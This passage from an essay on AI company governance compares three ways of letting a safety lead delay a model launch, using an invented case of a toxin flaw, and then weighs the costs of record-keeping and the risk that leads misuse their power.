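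### One launch under three arrangements

The invented launch shows how the devices work together. The safety team finds the toxin flaw six days before a Tuesday release and needs two weeks to fix it. Suppose the lead puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, while the chief executive puts it closer to 2% and wants to keep the date.

| | Advice only | Joint sign-off | Delay right with signed override |
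|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the flaw by Tuesday | The lead's team and the chief executive | Also the board, which has both written positions | Also the board, if the chief executive overrides |
| Who decides | Chief executive | Both, or the board if they disagree | The lead for 14 days, unless the chief executive signs an override |
| What happens on Tuesday | The model launches | The model waits until both sign or the board rules | The model waits, or launches with a signed override |
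| Who should answer if people die | Chief executive, if anyone can prove what they knew | Whoever signed, or the directors who voted to launch | Whoever signed the override |

Under the first arrangement, who is held responsible depends on the wording of the lead's email. If the lead wrote "some residual concerns about chemistry", the chief executive can honestly claim not to have understood, and the lead may look careless despite having raised the problem in time.

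Joint sign-off means disagreements are argued before the launch. Suppose the board meets on Saturday and votes to launch on Tuesday. The directors have then heard the 10% estimate and rejected it, which is a much stronger basis for holding them to account than a quarterly briefing. The danger is that the lead signs on Friday, before the board meets, in return for a promise to fix the flaw after release, and so becomes jointly responsible for a risk they had recommended against taking.

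In the third case, the chief executive has to write down why 2% is a better estimate than 10%. There may be a good reason, such as a new filter that the lead's team did not test. If there isn't, the chief executive may be uncomfortable enough about signing the claim to accept the two weeks. The lead answers only for the accuracy of the test report. If the fix isn't ready after 14 days, though, the lead's right expires and the lead can only give advice.

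The third arrangement fits most AI companies best, because it leaves the chief executive in charge and still produces a clear record. But it depends on a penalty that the chief executive takes seriously, and no current AI statute imposes one. Until one does, joint sign-off with a quick ruling from an independent committee protects the public better, though it delays launches more.

### What the devices cost

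Keeping records takes time from the people who should be testing models. The New York City Bar Association complained that new certification duties stretched compliance staff while adding to their personal risk. If a company makes 200 small updates a year and each record takes half a day, one person will spend 100 days on paperwork. Staff who expect a prosecutor to read their messages may also stop speculating in writing about what could go wrong, and speculation is often how a team finds a flaw.

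These rules are meant to slow launches, but they can also slow repairs. A patch that fixes the toxin flaw is also a release, and holding it for 14 days would leave the public exposed. Changes that only tighten safeguards need a faster process, with a check afterwards. A chief executive would be tempted to add new features to an urgent patch, so the lead should confirm within hours that it contains nothing else.

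Some leads will use their power badly, perhaps by delaying a harmless model out of excessive caution, trading approvals for a larger budget, or holding up a rival colleague's project. Others may lack the skill to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. The fixed length of a delay limits the damage, and written reasons let an outside evaluator check later whether the flaw was real. A lead who repeatedly stopped safe models should lose the job, but only with the board's consent and not during a disputed launch.

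The board would have to examine approvals as closely as delays. The sales team will complain about a needless two-week delay, but a reckless approval usually causes no harm, so nobody complains about it. If directors question only the delays, the lead will learn to approve too readily.
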